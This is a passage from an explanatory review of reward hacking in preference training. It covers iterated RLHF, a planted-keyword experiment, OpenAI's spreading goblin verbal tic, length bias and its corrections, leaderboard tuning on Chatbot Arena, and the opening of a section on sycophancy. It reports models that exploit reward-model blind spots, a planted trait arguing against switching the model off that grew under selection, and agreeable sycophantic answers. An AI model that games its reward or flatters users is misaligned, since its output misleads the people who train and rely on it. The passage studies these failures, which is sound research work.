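|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consults the simulated rater | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
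| Lookahead | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The test does not show that ordinary training collapsed, because Gauthier and colleagues compare the trained policies only with one another on TruthfulQA. They do not report the simulated rater's utility over the course of training or the untrained Llama model's performance. The ordinarily trained policy may have improved, but less than the others.

The 63.2 per cent is also hard to attribute to the steering term, because that version had the simulated rater's opinion of eight candidates per round, while ordinary training had the rater's opinion of one. A fair comparison would give ordinary training the same extra labels. Some of the advantage may also come from caution, because the judge was told to penalise confident false statements. In one published example, when asked which common vaccines permanently modify a person's DNA, the ordinary policy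 correctly answered that none do, while the policy that had consulted the rater declined to give information.

Lookahead is the fairer test, since it used no extra labels when selecting answers. If lookahead and ordinary training were equally good, a gap as large as 242 to 201 in either direction would turn up about 6 per cent of the time. The team trained each version only once, so the count doesn't measure how much the result would vary between training runs. In an earlier evaluation with a different judge, Llama-3.3-70B, the correction that consulted the rater won 56.6 per cent of decided comparisons. A cruder correction without access to the rater won 50.9 per cent, close to an even split.

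### When retraining helps and when it harms

Wolf and colleagues found that the gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with retraining, while in the ten-dimensional simulation, the policy drifted away from its target. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies differ in three important conditions.

| Condition | Simulation by Wolf and colleagues | Ten-dimensional simulation |
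|---|---|---|
| Capacity of the reward model | Larger models helped some policies | Larger models largely eliminated collapse |
| Retained data | Keeping everything worked best, but the newest batch alone also helped | Keeping everything helped; keeping the latest 500 samples or fewer did not reliably help |
| Starting policy | Restarting was safest, continuing was worst | Training always continued from the last policy |

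The ordinary policy in the ten-dimensional simulation thus started in the way that also did worst in Wolf and colleagues' study. Restarting it each round might have prevented the drift, but Gauthier and colleagues did not test this. In the linear example a restart would make no difference, because the policy already computes its best answer from scratch every round and the error persists only in the reward model. Restarting can therefore help a policy that has become too uniform to learn, but it can't fix a reward model that is too simple for its task.

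Keeping all the data would not fix the linear reward model either. Wherever the policy settled, samples from there would eventually outnumber all the others, and the fit would return to the same slope. Retained data help only if the reward model has enough capacity to fit them. A small neural network can make better use of old samples because it can represent a score that rises and then falls.

The variety of the data may explain why a batch of 1,000 new comparisons helped in one study while 500 samples did little in the other. Each batch in Wolf and colleagues' study covered 1,000 different instructions. In the ten-dimensional simulation, the samples came from around a single point, and their spread shrank during training. Hundreds of samples from nearly the same place give a reward model little information about other regions.

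Anthropic and Meta both kept their old comparisons, which is one of the favourable conditions, and Anthropic also restarted its policies. The reward model's capacity is a greater worry. NVIDIA has already had trouble with reward models smaller than the policy, and human judgements of quality are far more complicated than a single smooth peak. Nobody knows how large a reward model would have to be to represent those judgements well enough.

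### Do policies and evaluators share blind spots?

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), attributes reward hacking to three forces. Developers compress complicated human aims into a simple score, strong optimisation exploits what the score leaves out, and policies and evaluators adapt to each other. According to the survey, this mutual adaptation often leads policies and evaluators to converge on shared blind spots instead of eliminating them.

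The linear example shows how a reward model and a policy can share a blind spot. The reward model undervalues the best answer, so the policy never produces it, and retraining therefore doesn't correct the reward model's error. Wang and colleagues list limited model capacity as one cause of compression, which fits the finding that larger reward models largely eliminated the collapse.

The word "often" needs more support. Wolf and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, except for some of the policies that continued from earlier rounds. Their study could support the claim that blind spots persist under poor training choices, but not that they usually persist. Gauthier and colleagues' simulations show that blind spots can persist and identify conditions that make this more likely. Neither study measures how often this happens when large chat models are trained.

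Wang and colleagues also suggest that co-adaptation teaches a model to treat its evaluator as a target to game. The simulations have no bearing on this claim, which is about what the model has learned to represent. The policy in the ten-dimensional simulation is essentially a list of ten numbers, and it drifted from the peak without any representation of the reward model.

Comparing the policy's answers with an older version's, as Meta did, can expose a blind spot that the policy's answers share. If the older version has it too, developers need answers from a different model or a human writer. In the linear example, a single label at the target would reveal an error of 6.5 points.

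## Traits that happen to accompany good answers: a keyword experiment and OpenAI's goblins

In the linear example, retraining preserved an error because the reward model was too simple to represent what raters wanted. A large reward model can still go wrong because preference comparisons record which answer won but not why. If the better answers also tend to share an irrelevant trait, a preference for that trait explains the comparisons as well as a preference for better answers does.

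Suppose the better goldfish poems all happen to mention the moon. Raters who care only about quality will nearly always pick the poem that mentions it. A reward model can then predict their choices by scoring quality, mentions of the moon or a mixture of the two, and the moon is much easier to detect. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes the problem in causal terms. Some factors in an answer determine its true reward and others, such as length, do not, but an ordinary reward model can use both. Developers want a score that stays the same when only an irrelevant factor changes.

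### An experiment with the word "AI"

In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model so that its good answers tended to mention "AI", whatever the question, and its poor answers did not. They then gave it ordinary preference training. The model answered each of 5,120 prompts four times, and GPT-4.1, acting as a simulated rater, ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. The best and worst answers to each prompt became a preference comparison.

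At the start, 19 per cent of the policy's answers contained the keyword. After either RLHF or DPO, nearly all of them did. Best-of-n with n = 16 raised the share from 20 to 60 per cent. GPT-4.1 also rated the answers as better as the keyword spread.

When GPT-4.1, the simulated rater, compared two answers with similar content, it preferred the one without the keyword 79.4 per cent of the time. But the training comparisons rarely paired a good answer containing the keyword with a good answer without it. In 41.2 per cent of them, only the winning answer contained the keyword, while in 0.1 per cent only the losing answer did. Unlike the rater, the reward model fitted to this data favoured the keyword, giving the higher score to the version that contained it in 76.9 per cent of matched pairs.

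Hahm and colleagues checked the labels by asking 20 people to each pick the best and worst of four answers to 50 prompts. Only the best answer contained the keyword for 36.1 per cent of the 993 usable prompts, and only the worst did for 1.3 per cent. The pattern in the training data was therefore not peculiar to GPT-4.1. However, the participants did not judge matched pairs, so it is not known whether they would also have preferred the answers without the keyword, as GPT-4.1 did.

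The researchers use "alignment tampering" to mean a policy's influence over the preference data used to train it. The experiment doesn't depend on the policy having any intent, though the term suggests it. The researchers themselves linked the keyword to quality, and the effect then arose through ordinary training.

When answers with and without the keyword were about equally good, best-of-n no longer made the keyword more common. The keyword appeared only in the winning answer in 5.7 per cent of comparisons and only in the losing answer in 9.2 per cent. In another version, where keyword answers were only slightly better than the rest, best-of-16 raised the share of answers with the keyword from 11 to 33 per cent.

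Hahm and colleagues call this last case a "weak" correlation. The quality gap was small but extremely consistent. Where only one answer in a comparison had the keyword, that answer won 97 per cent of the time. Part of this consistency comes from comparing the best of four answers with the worst, which makes any association look more reliable than it would between two answers drawn at random.

### The reward model's taste and the policy's habits

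In the main experiment, the keyword could spread for two reasons, which the team tested separately. The reward model had come to give higher scores for the word itself. The policy also put the word in its best answers, so even a reward model that gave the word no weight would tend to pick answers containing it.

To test the effect of the policy's habit, the experiment replaced its reward model with four public ones that had never been trained on the policy's answers. On matched pairs, all four usually scored the keyword-free version higher. But when they were used to select among the policy's own answers, the share of selected answers containing the keyword rose with n. The covariance formula derived earlier predicts this, even for a trait that lowers the score. More accurate scoring cannot fix the problem while the policy produces few good answers without the keyword.

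To isolate the reward model's effect, Hahm and colleagues trained reward models on the skewed comparisons and used them to train two models without the planted habit. At the checkpoints with the best answers, the keyword's share had risen from 10 to 21 per cent in one model and from 11 to 15 per cent in the other. The rise to nearly 100 per cent in the main experiment was far larger, which suggests that it depended heavily on the planted habit. The comparison is rough, because the models differed in size and the share might have been higher at other checkpoints.

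Even when the skewed comparisons made up only 5 per cent of an otherwise ordinary dataset, best-of-n amplified the keyword about as much as it did with the original skewed data. The content of the trait also mattered little. The team planted nine others, including praise for Nike, populist propaganda and arguments against switching the model off, and best-of-n made all of them more common.

### Five rounds of labelling

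Further rounds of iterated RLHF should expose a habit like this. Hahm and colleagues ran five rounds, pooling all comparisons and restarting the policy each time, the setup that had worked best for Wolf and colleagues. The keyword spread in the second and third rounds as it had in the first. It spread more slowly in the fourth and much less in the fifth, but by then the answers were also improving more slowly.

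| Answers containing the keyword | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the winner | 41.21% | 22.48% | 16.88% |
| Both | 3.12% | 49.69% | 64.52% |
| Neither | 55.55% | 27.77% | 18.56% |
| Only the loser | 0.12% | 0.06% | 0.04% |

Each later round added 2,560 comparisons to the original 5,120, so these percentages can be converted into counts. After the first round, the data contained about six comparisons in which an answer without the keyword beat one with it. There were still about six after the fifth round, so more than 10,000 new comparisons had added practically no evidence against the keyword.

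Both answers contained the keyword in about 95 per cent of the new comparisons, an example of the shifting comparisons described at the start. Here the shift happened to weaken the trait, because the new pairs diluted the old ones that had given the keyword credit. A few hundred good answers with the keyword edited out would have tested its value directly.

Much of the loss of quality may come from the experiment's design. This policy had learned to write well with the keyword and badly without it, so discouraging the word also discouraged good answers. A normal chat model can usually drop a verbal habit without losing the content.

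Reward models designed to resist hacking showed the same trade-off. With an earlier version of the information-theoretic reward model by Miao and colleagues, the keyword appeared in at most 59 per cent of answers, but the trained policy beat the original only 64 per cent of the time. Averaging the weights of several reward models produced a policy that won more than 90 per cent of comparisons but used the keyword in every answer. Like the ensembles discussed earlier, weight averaging offers little protection against a mistake that all the models share.

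### How often the coincidence arises naturally

Hahm and colleagues say it remains an open question whether this happens in standard training. In their main experiment, when only one of the two answers contained the keyword, that answer won more than 99 per cent of the time. Traits that nobody planted predict the winning answer much less reliably.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset used to train several popular open reward models. Answers heavy with jargon beat answers that weren't 54.4 per cent of the time, close to the 55 per cent assumed for rhymed poems. Answers laid out as lists beat those that weren't 65.5 per cent of the time.

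The team then had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one trait at a time, and had people and reward models choose between the versions. Averaged over five traits, including jargon, vagueness and flattery, the correlation between having more of the trait and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model. This is the same reversal as in the keyword experiment, where the rater was mildly against the trait and the reward model favoured it, except that nobody set this one up deliberately.

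This is the best evidence that the problem occurs outside the laboratory, but the human judges compared only 100 rewritten pairs per trait and had not labelled the training data themselves. They may also have disliked clumsiness in the rewriting that the reward models missed.

*UNMASK* (2026) describes a program that searches for superficial features that predict the preferred answer. One feature it found in the maths questions of RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, was a teacherly opening sentence.

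A trait can be as small as a single word. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had two versions of a small Llama model continue 9,853 medical abstracts. The base model used "underscore" as a verb about 4 times per million words, while the chat version, which Meta had also trained on preferences, used it 125 times. Because the two versions also differed in other training, the researchers tested whether people like such words. They recruited 400 participants from countries where companies often hire raters, including some in Africa and Asia. Each pair of abstracts they showed participants was generated from the same notes, but one abstract had many of the words the chat model overused and the other had few. Participants chose the one with many 52.4 per cent of the time.

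Juzek and Ward suggest that raters skimming unfamiliar text may take certain words as a sign of quality. Their evidence that raters prefer these words is weaker than it looks. The main test treats 4,039 ratings as independent, although they came from about 210 people judging 30 pairs. A second analysis allows for differences between people and pairs, but it tests whether the rate at which raters chose the version with these words differs from zero, rather than from the half expected by chance. The standard error in that analysis is about 1.6 percentage points, so chance alone would produce a gap from a half as large as the one observed about 13 per cent of the time.

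A real preference of that size would still matter, because it corresponds to a reward advantage of about 0.1. At the penalty weight used for the rhymed poems, that advantage multiplies the odds of the trait by nearly seven. Training can magnify preferences too slight for a study of several hundred people to detect with confidence. Claims about larger habits of style are also hard to confirm. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) extends the argument from single words to a rhetorical figure in which a writer corrects a phrase for emphasis, but acknowledges that the link to preference training is only an inference.

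### Collecting more than a winner

One remedy is to ask raters for their reasons. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which describes one of the human datasets NVIDIA used for Nemotron-Cascade 2, includes a written justification with each preference, averaging 215 characters. A rater who writes "more accurate" tells developers what they meant to reward. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only which answer won, and raters can't report an influence they haven't noticed. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) proposes using a language model to infer the likely reasons for existing choices. This is cheaper, but the reasons must be inferred from the same ambiguous pair of answers.

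Ties can help a reward model separate a trait from quality even when raters don't explain their judgments. If raters find a poem about the moon and a poem without it equally good, the model has to give them closer scores, which limits how much it can reward mentions of the moon. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes a way to choose the ties that should most reduce reliance on irrelevant traits. Meta instead dropped near-ties from its Llama 3 data, though for other reasons.

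Bharadwaj and colleagues took another approach and added the missing comparisons, in which they marked the answer with the exaggerated trait as the worse one. Fine-tuning the reward models on these pairs reduced their average disagreement with people from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent and had little effect on their scores on a standard test of reward models. To use this method, developers must know which trait to exaggerate.

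Hahm and colleagues tried to find the trait without knowing it in advance. They sampled 512 answers to each prompt and checked whether the answers formed two separate groups in a model's internal representation, one with high rewards and one with low rewards. More than half of the prompts flagged by this test were false alarms.

### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the discovery that ChatGPT was using the word "goblin" more often to complaints in November 2025 that the new GPT-5.1 model was too familiar in conversation. Staff were checking the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked them to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the model's launch and "gremlin" by 52 per cent, which did not seem alarming at the time.

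The words became even more common with GPT-5.4, and this time staff found where they were concentrated. ChatGPT offered an optional "Nerdy" personality, which instructed the model to be playful and enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of "goblin", so its average response mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the average response without it.

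The loop began with a reward OpenAI designed to encourage the Nerdy style. To audit it, staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2 per cent of the datasets, the reward tended to score answers containing either word higher. Reinforcement learning on this reward made such answers more common.

The habit then spread beyond the Nerdy personality. Training applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions. The same network produces both kinds of answer, and nothing in the training confined the change to the Nerdy ones. The absolute increase outside the Nerdy style was still small, because goblins were much rarer there to begin with.

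Finally, answers written by the model became fine-tuning examples. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as verbal tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. A model trained on such examples learns the habit as part of normal writing, before any reward is applied.

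Reusing a model's answers to train the next model compounds the effect of a reward. In an earlier calculation, one round of training raised the share of answers with a trait from 0.1 per cent to only about 5 per cent. If the next model is trained on those answers, the same reward raises the share to 75 per cent.

A model trained only to imitate examples would show the habit about as often as the examples do. The habit grows only if something selects for it, such as another round of reward or a preference for high-scoring answers when choosing the examples. Imitation can also spread the habit to ordinary conversation if an answer written in the Nerdy style becomes an example for it.

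In the loop that OpenAI describes, the policy changed the starting point of later models, but there is no evidence that it changed the reward. The loop is therefore amplification repeated across generations of models, and it does not require co-adaptation. OpenAI adds that reused answers can also reinforce a habit through preference data, which could change what a reward model learns. It reports finding the creatures in fine-tuning data but does not say whether they were also in its preference data.

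### What the audit left open, and what the fixes did

The 76.2 per cent figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many datasets there were or how much higher the answers with creatures scored. OpenAI concludes that it had unknowingly given especially high rewards to metaphors with creatures. But the audit compared different answers to the same task, not versions of one answer with and without the goblin. The answers with goblins may have scored higher because they were more playful, which the reward was meant to encourage. Matched pairs like those in the keyword experiment could have distinguished between these explanations.

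It is also unclear whether human judgement was involved. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) attributes the success of playful responses to high rankings from human evaluators. OpenAI mentions no human evaluators in its account and does not explain how it produced the Nerdy reward. Raters may have enjoyed the goblins, or liked playful answers that happened to contain them. Or a language model may have scored answers against a description of the personality and introduced a bias of its own. The case therefore provides no evidence about whether raters' standards changed as goblins became more common.

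OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins less often. Retiring it removed the setting in which goblins were most common but did not change the model itself. The company also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered training data containing creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had already started training. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, whose instructions had first encouraged the habit, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI does not say how much of the increase came from the reused examples and how much from any training on the old reward.

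According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a standing instruction in Codex not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. An instruction like this suppresses the words without removing the learned tendency. OpenAI also published a command to delete the instruction, for users who wanted the model to mention the creatures again.

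Removing the reward and filtering the data address the cause more directly, but OpenAI's account gives no results for a model trained entirely after those changes. The word filter also covers only the creatures staff had identified. If the old reward favoured playfulness in general and a new one does too, another playful word could spread the same way.

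## Longer and better formatted answers

Length is harder to judge than a verbal tic, such as mentioning goblins in an answer about tax, because an extra paragraph may be useful. Length is also the best-measured easy proxy, because software can count words without judging quality.

### How much of the reward came from length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with RLHF on three sets of comparisons. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to general questions. Stack ranks answers to technical questions by the votes they received on Stack Exchange. The synthetic set, RLCD, contains pairs of answers that a language model wrote from prompts designed to make one better than the other. The models are old, but the measurements are simple and the later work in this area builds on them.

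The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. To see how much of the rise in reward came from this growth, the researchers grouped answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after training within each band. Increases within bands, which reflect improvement beyond added length, accounted for only 2 per cent of the total gain on WebGPT, 27 per cent on RLCD and 53 per cent on Stack.

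The 2 per cent figure needs some caution because the trained policy's WebGPT answers were so much longer that few length bands contained answers from both before and after training. With a stronger KL penalty, the answers averaged 120 tokens and the share rose to 15 per cent, but the gain was much smaller. Stack's figure may be higher partly because many answers there were already close to the length limit before training and had little room to get longer.

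The team then discarded the reward model and rewarded length alone:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The reward is highest when an answer has exactly $L$ tokens. The researchers set $L$ between 120 and 250, depending on the dataset. Simulated raters built on OpenAI's models compared answers from the model trained on this reward with answers from the model before RLHF.

| Win rate against the model before RLHF | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
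|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with the learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| RLHF with the length reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Length reward without a KL penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| Longest of eight answers, no RLHF | 48% | 57% | 52% |

A reward that ignores content did about as well as one learned from thousands of comparisons. A preference for length among the simulated raters doesn't explain this on its own. In the last row, the longest of eight answers on WebGPT and RLCD was longer on average than what the length-trained policy wrote, but it won only about half the time. So the length-trained policy must have improved in some other way too. Singhal and colleagues suggest that padding and repetition incur a large KL penalty, so the policy can reach the target length with the least penalty by describing things more fully. They didn't test this directly, but the third row fits it, at least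 on RLCD, where removing the penalty made answers much longer and the advantage almost vanished.

### Why length is so easy

Length is easy for a reward model to fit because every comparison contains some information about it. In the three datasets, a rule that always picks the longer answer agreed with the labels 56, 60 and 63 per cent of the time. WebGPT's labels favoured longer answers the least, yet its reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72 among answers to the same prompt.

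Singhal and colleagues followed individual training pairs to see how this happened. On most pairs, the reward model never learned to score the two answers far apart. In most of the pairs it separated confidently, the longer answer was the preferred one. Its most confident mistakes were mostly on pairs where the shorter answer was preferred. The model seems to have learned about length from a fairly small group of easy examples and to have learned little from the rest.

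Length is cheap for the policy as well. Suppose that after each sentence a policy stops with a probability of 10 per cent, so that its answers average ten sentences. Lowering that probability to 5 per cent doubles the average. If the policy writes each sentence as before, the KL divergence is

$$\ln\frac{0.05}{0.10} + 19\,\ln\frac{0.95}{0.90} \approx 0.33 \text{ nats}$$

That is a small fraction of the distance that OpenAI's summarisation policies moved in 2020, so a KL penalty strict enough to prevent it would allow hardly any other change.

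Longer answers are sometimes better. Raters are right to prefer a recipe that includes the oven temperature to a shorter one that leaves it out. Removing the length imbalance from the preference data can show how much of the growth is useful. Singhal and colleagues discarded comparisons until the longer answer won as often as the shorter one, then trained new reward models. On Stack, much of the ordinary RLHF policy's length turned out to be unnecessary. The policy trained with the new reward model averaged 148 tokens, fewer than before RLHF, and simulated raters preferred it to the ordinary one 57 per cent of the time.

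On WebGPT, the balanced reward model predicted only 53 per cent of choices correctly, down from 62. Either length was part of what those raters valued, or the reward model had learned little besides length. On RLCD, balancing barely reduced the correlation between reward and length, so the results differed across all three datasets.

### A separate score for length

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, left the data alone and changed the reward model. Theirs gives each answer two scores, one for quality ($r_Q$) and one for length ($r_L$), and fits the sum of the two to raters' choices. Training minimises, in outline,

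$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}(r_Q + r_L) \;+\; |\rho(r_Q, \ell)| \;-\; \rho(r_L, \ell) \;+\; |w_Q \cdot w_L|$$

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The next two terms, where $\rho$ is correlation and $\ell$ is the number of tokens, push the quality score's correlation with length towards zero and the length score's towards one. The last term pushes $w_Q$ and $w_L$, the weights that turn the network's internal features into the two scores, towards being perpendicular, which discourages the scores from using the same features. Developers then discard the length score and train the policy on the quality score alone.

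On human comparisons from the OpenAssistant project, the rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01. Accuracy fell only from 70.1 to 69.2 per cent, so the method seems to correct the length bias with almost no drawback.

The quality score was much less accurate when raters had chosen the shorter answer. It agreed with them on only 45 per cent of those pairs, which is worse than guessing, compared with 82 per cent of the pairs where they had chosen the longer one. Raters chose the longer answer in about 66 per cent of the test pairs, so the quality score must have favoured it in roughly 73 per cent. The ordinary reward model favoured it in about 78 per cent.

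A score with no correlation with length can still favour longer answers, probably because the correlation pools answers to different prompts, while a rater compares two answers to the same prompt. If questions that call for long answers tend to get lower scores, a score can favour the longer answer to each question and still show no overall trend.

The policies trained on the quality score improved. Chen and colleagues compared policies at equal average length, so a judge's preference for longer answers can't explain the result. GPT-4 scored the *ODIN* policies higher than policies trained on an ordinary reward model, even when those had a length penalty, as long as answers averaged at least 210 tokens. Eight college students judging answers of matched length also preferred the *ODIN* policies, though they weren't typical raters because their instructions listed brevity among the criteria.

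### When a correction moves the problem elsewhere

Correcting for length may also change other traits. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) uses its title as the term for a correction that removes one bias from the reward and so redirects optimisation onto other traits correlated with that bias.

In their main experiment, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a strong public reward model, with a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens and four training runs at each setting. As the penalty rose, average answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. Accuracy didn't change on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but it fell from 56 to 41 per cent on TriviaQA, where the model has to supply the answer itself. The policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became a poorer guide to whether its answers were right. The same training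 without the penalty left accuracy and confidence unchanged, so the penalty caused these changes.

The covariance formula derived earlier explains why something of this kind should happen. If $c$ is the charge per token, a small penalty changes the average amount of any trait $f$ by about

$$\Delta_f \approx -\frac{c}{\beta}\,\operatorname{Cov}(f, \ell)$$

with the covariance taken over the answers that the policy would write without the penalty. Traits that go with short answers spread, and traits that go with long answers recede.

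The formula doesn't require the reward model to score the trait highly. Lamparth and colleagues argue that reward models favour confident phrasing, so optimisation increases confidence once longer answers no longer raise the reward. But hedges also add length, and a policy penalised for length may drop them for that reason alone. The rise in confidence was also small compared with the 15-point fall in accuracy, so the policy became overconfident mainly by being wrong more often, perhaps because it had less room to work towards an answer. The experiment clearly shows that the penalty did harm, but it is much weaker evidence that optimisation shifted to confidence.

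A length penalty might also affect sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. The researchers looked at 14,375 replies from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't. By the formula, a length penalty should therefore encourage taking the poster's side in such conversations. But the policy's sycophancy didn't change measurably in the training experiment.

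Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by what happens to true quality and to the unwanted traits that it did not target:

| True quality | Other unwanted traits unchanged | Another unwanted trait changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stayed the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Fell | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The definition is broader than its name suggests, because it counts any change in another unwanted trait, including a decline. In the example used to prove the main theorem, the second bias also shrinks in the "harmful substitution" case.

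The theorem shows that no test on a fixed collection of answers can distinguish success, contaminated success, harmful substitution and overcorrection, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. The proof pairs one reward model, one correction and one set of test answers with four starting policies. Removing the reward for length improves quality if longer answers from the starting policy tend to be worse, and lowers it if they tend to be better. The test gives the same result in every case because it doesn't use the starting policy.

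The team also retested a published correction that estimates how scores usually rise with length and subtracts the trend. Across five reward models on AlpacaEval's instructions, it cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length, again pooled over all prompts, from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original bias towards longer ones. With one reward model, the correction lowered the accuracy of best-of-n on school maths problems by 3.6 points. Both best-of-n and reinforcement learning compare answers to the same prompt, so length bias should be measured within prompts.

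Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend that developers test the corrected reward model in best-of-n sampling or a short training run, starting from at least two policies of different origin. Developers should then report changes in correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy. They should also report how much the correction shrinks the spread of the scores, because halving every score has the same effect on training as doubling the KL penalty. If quality falls, they should try weaker versions of the correction. If one of those helps, the original correction was too strong. If none does, the correction removed something useful.

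The team surveyed 30 published corrections, and none came with all the evidence needed to show that it had worked. Twelve came with reports of better policies but no tracking of the other traits. Even the full test covers only the traits that developers think to measure, so it could miss an unexpected one.

### Votes from the public

Developers also learn what people like from public votes. On Chatbot Arena, a site that began at the University of California, Berkeley, visitors submit a prompt to two anonymous models and pick the answer they prefer. The site uses the votes to rank models with a system similar to the one used in chess. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, notes that billions of dollars of investment are judged partly on these scores, so developers have a strong reason to tune their models to the voters. Developers can also train models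 directly on the votes, as NVIDIA did with Nemotron-Cascade 2.

The site's operators, who have published as LMSYS, LMArena and Arena, looked into the influence of style early on. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) starts from two puzzles, the high rank of OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini and the low rank of Claude. When the operators controlled for length and for markdown, the markup that produces headings, lists and bold type, the ranking changed. Statistical control of this kind adds a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

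$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(\theta_A - \theta_B + \gamma\,(s_A - s_B)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the strength of each model, $s$ measures the style of its answer and $\gamma$ is how strongly votes follow style. Ranking the models by $\theta$ estimates how they would rank if their answers had the same style.

The estimate has the same weakness as the other corrections for length. If better models write longer answers because they include more useful information, $\gamma$ absorbs part of their real advantage. The operators later noticed that newer models seemed more emotionally expressive than older ones, and LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and emotional tone to the controls. Arena concedes that the analysis is observational and that a positive tone may correlate with better answers. Even with more controls, developers still have a reason to look for traits that the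 controls omit, much as a length penalty favours traits that it doesn't penalise.

### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta announced its Llama 4 models and advertised a score of 1417 on the site. The small print, which Willison quotes, attributed the score to an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model, which wasn't the version people could download. After complaints, the operators published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. According to The Decoder (2025), its answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

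The operators added the public version to the site, where it ranked 32nd, according to a user's post included in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. In a statement reproduced by Willison, the operators wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the first version had been customised "to optimize for human preference", and they announced a policy change. Despite its headline, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules had not expressly forbidden customised versions and that Meta had labelled the model experimental.

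The gap between the two versions shows how far tuning for conversation can move a model in the ranking. But Meta may have changed more than length, formatting and emoticons, and the published contests can't show how much of the gap came from these traits.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by researchers at the AI company Cohere and several research institutions, argues that the problem went beyond one model. It reports that a few developers could test several private versions on the site and publish only the best score, and that one developer tested 27 versions.

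Choosing the best of 27 scores inflates the result even if the versions are equally good. If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest will be about 20 points too high on average. If the versions do differ, the developer is also running a kind of best-of-n with the public as the reward model, and the winner will tend to be the version that best fits voters' tastes, including their taste for style.

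According to The Decoder, the study also found that models from Google and OpenAI had the highest sampling rates, at over 34 per cent, which gave those companies more voting data on what users like.

LMArena rejected the study's conclusions in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It thanked the researchers and said it planned improvements, but it disputed parts of the analysis and called one claim unsupported by evidence. It also explained that the site shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience. That policy is reasonable, but it can still send most of the data to the companies that already have the best models.

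### Did voters change, or did developers learn what they liked?

Answers on the site may have become longer and more heavily formatted because voters came to expect it, or because developers got better at supplying what voters already liked. The Llama 4 episode supports the second explanation. The same public judged both versions of Maverick within a short time, so a change in taste can't explain the gap between them.

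Before the site existed, OpenAI's trained raters in 2020 and the WebGPT raters also slightly preferred longer answers, and a steady preference of that size is enough to be amplified. But these raters were different people from the site's voters and did different tasks, so comparing the two groups could easily miss a slow change in taste.

Answers would become longer and more decorated whether or not voters' taste changed, so this growth is not evidence of a change in taste. To detect one, $\gamma$ should be estimated separately for each period, using votes between the same few old models, kept unchanged on the site. Otherwise, as every new model adopts the same style, the differences in style shrink and $\gamma$ becomes hard to measure. The voters also change over time, so the comparison should follow people who voted in both periods. If $\gamma$ holds steady for them while new models' answers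 keep growing, developers have learned a stable taste. If it rises, voters have come to expect the style, and if it falls, they are tiring of it.

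## Answers that agree with the user

Unlike length, agreement depends on what the user believes, so detecting it takes some understanding of both the prompt and the answer. Excessive agreement, or sycophancy, became a public problem in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because the model had become too agreeable. Researchers had already found a preference for agreement in the human comparisons used to train chat models.

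### What raters and reward models favoured in 2023

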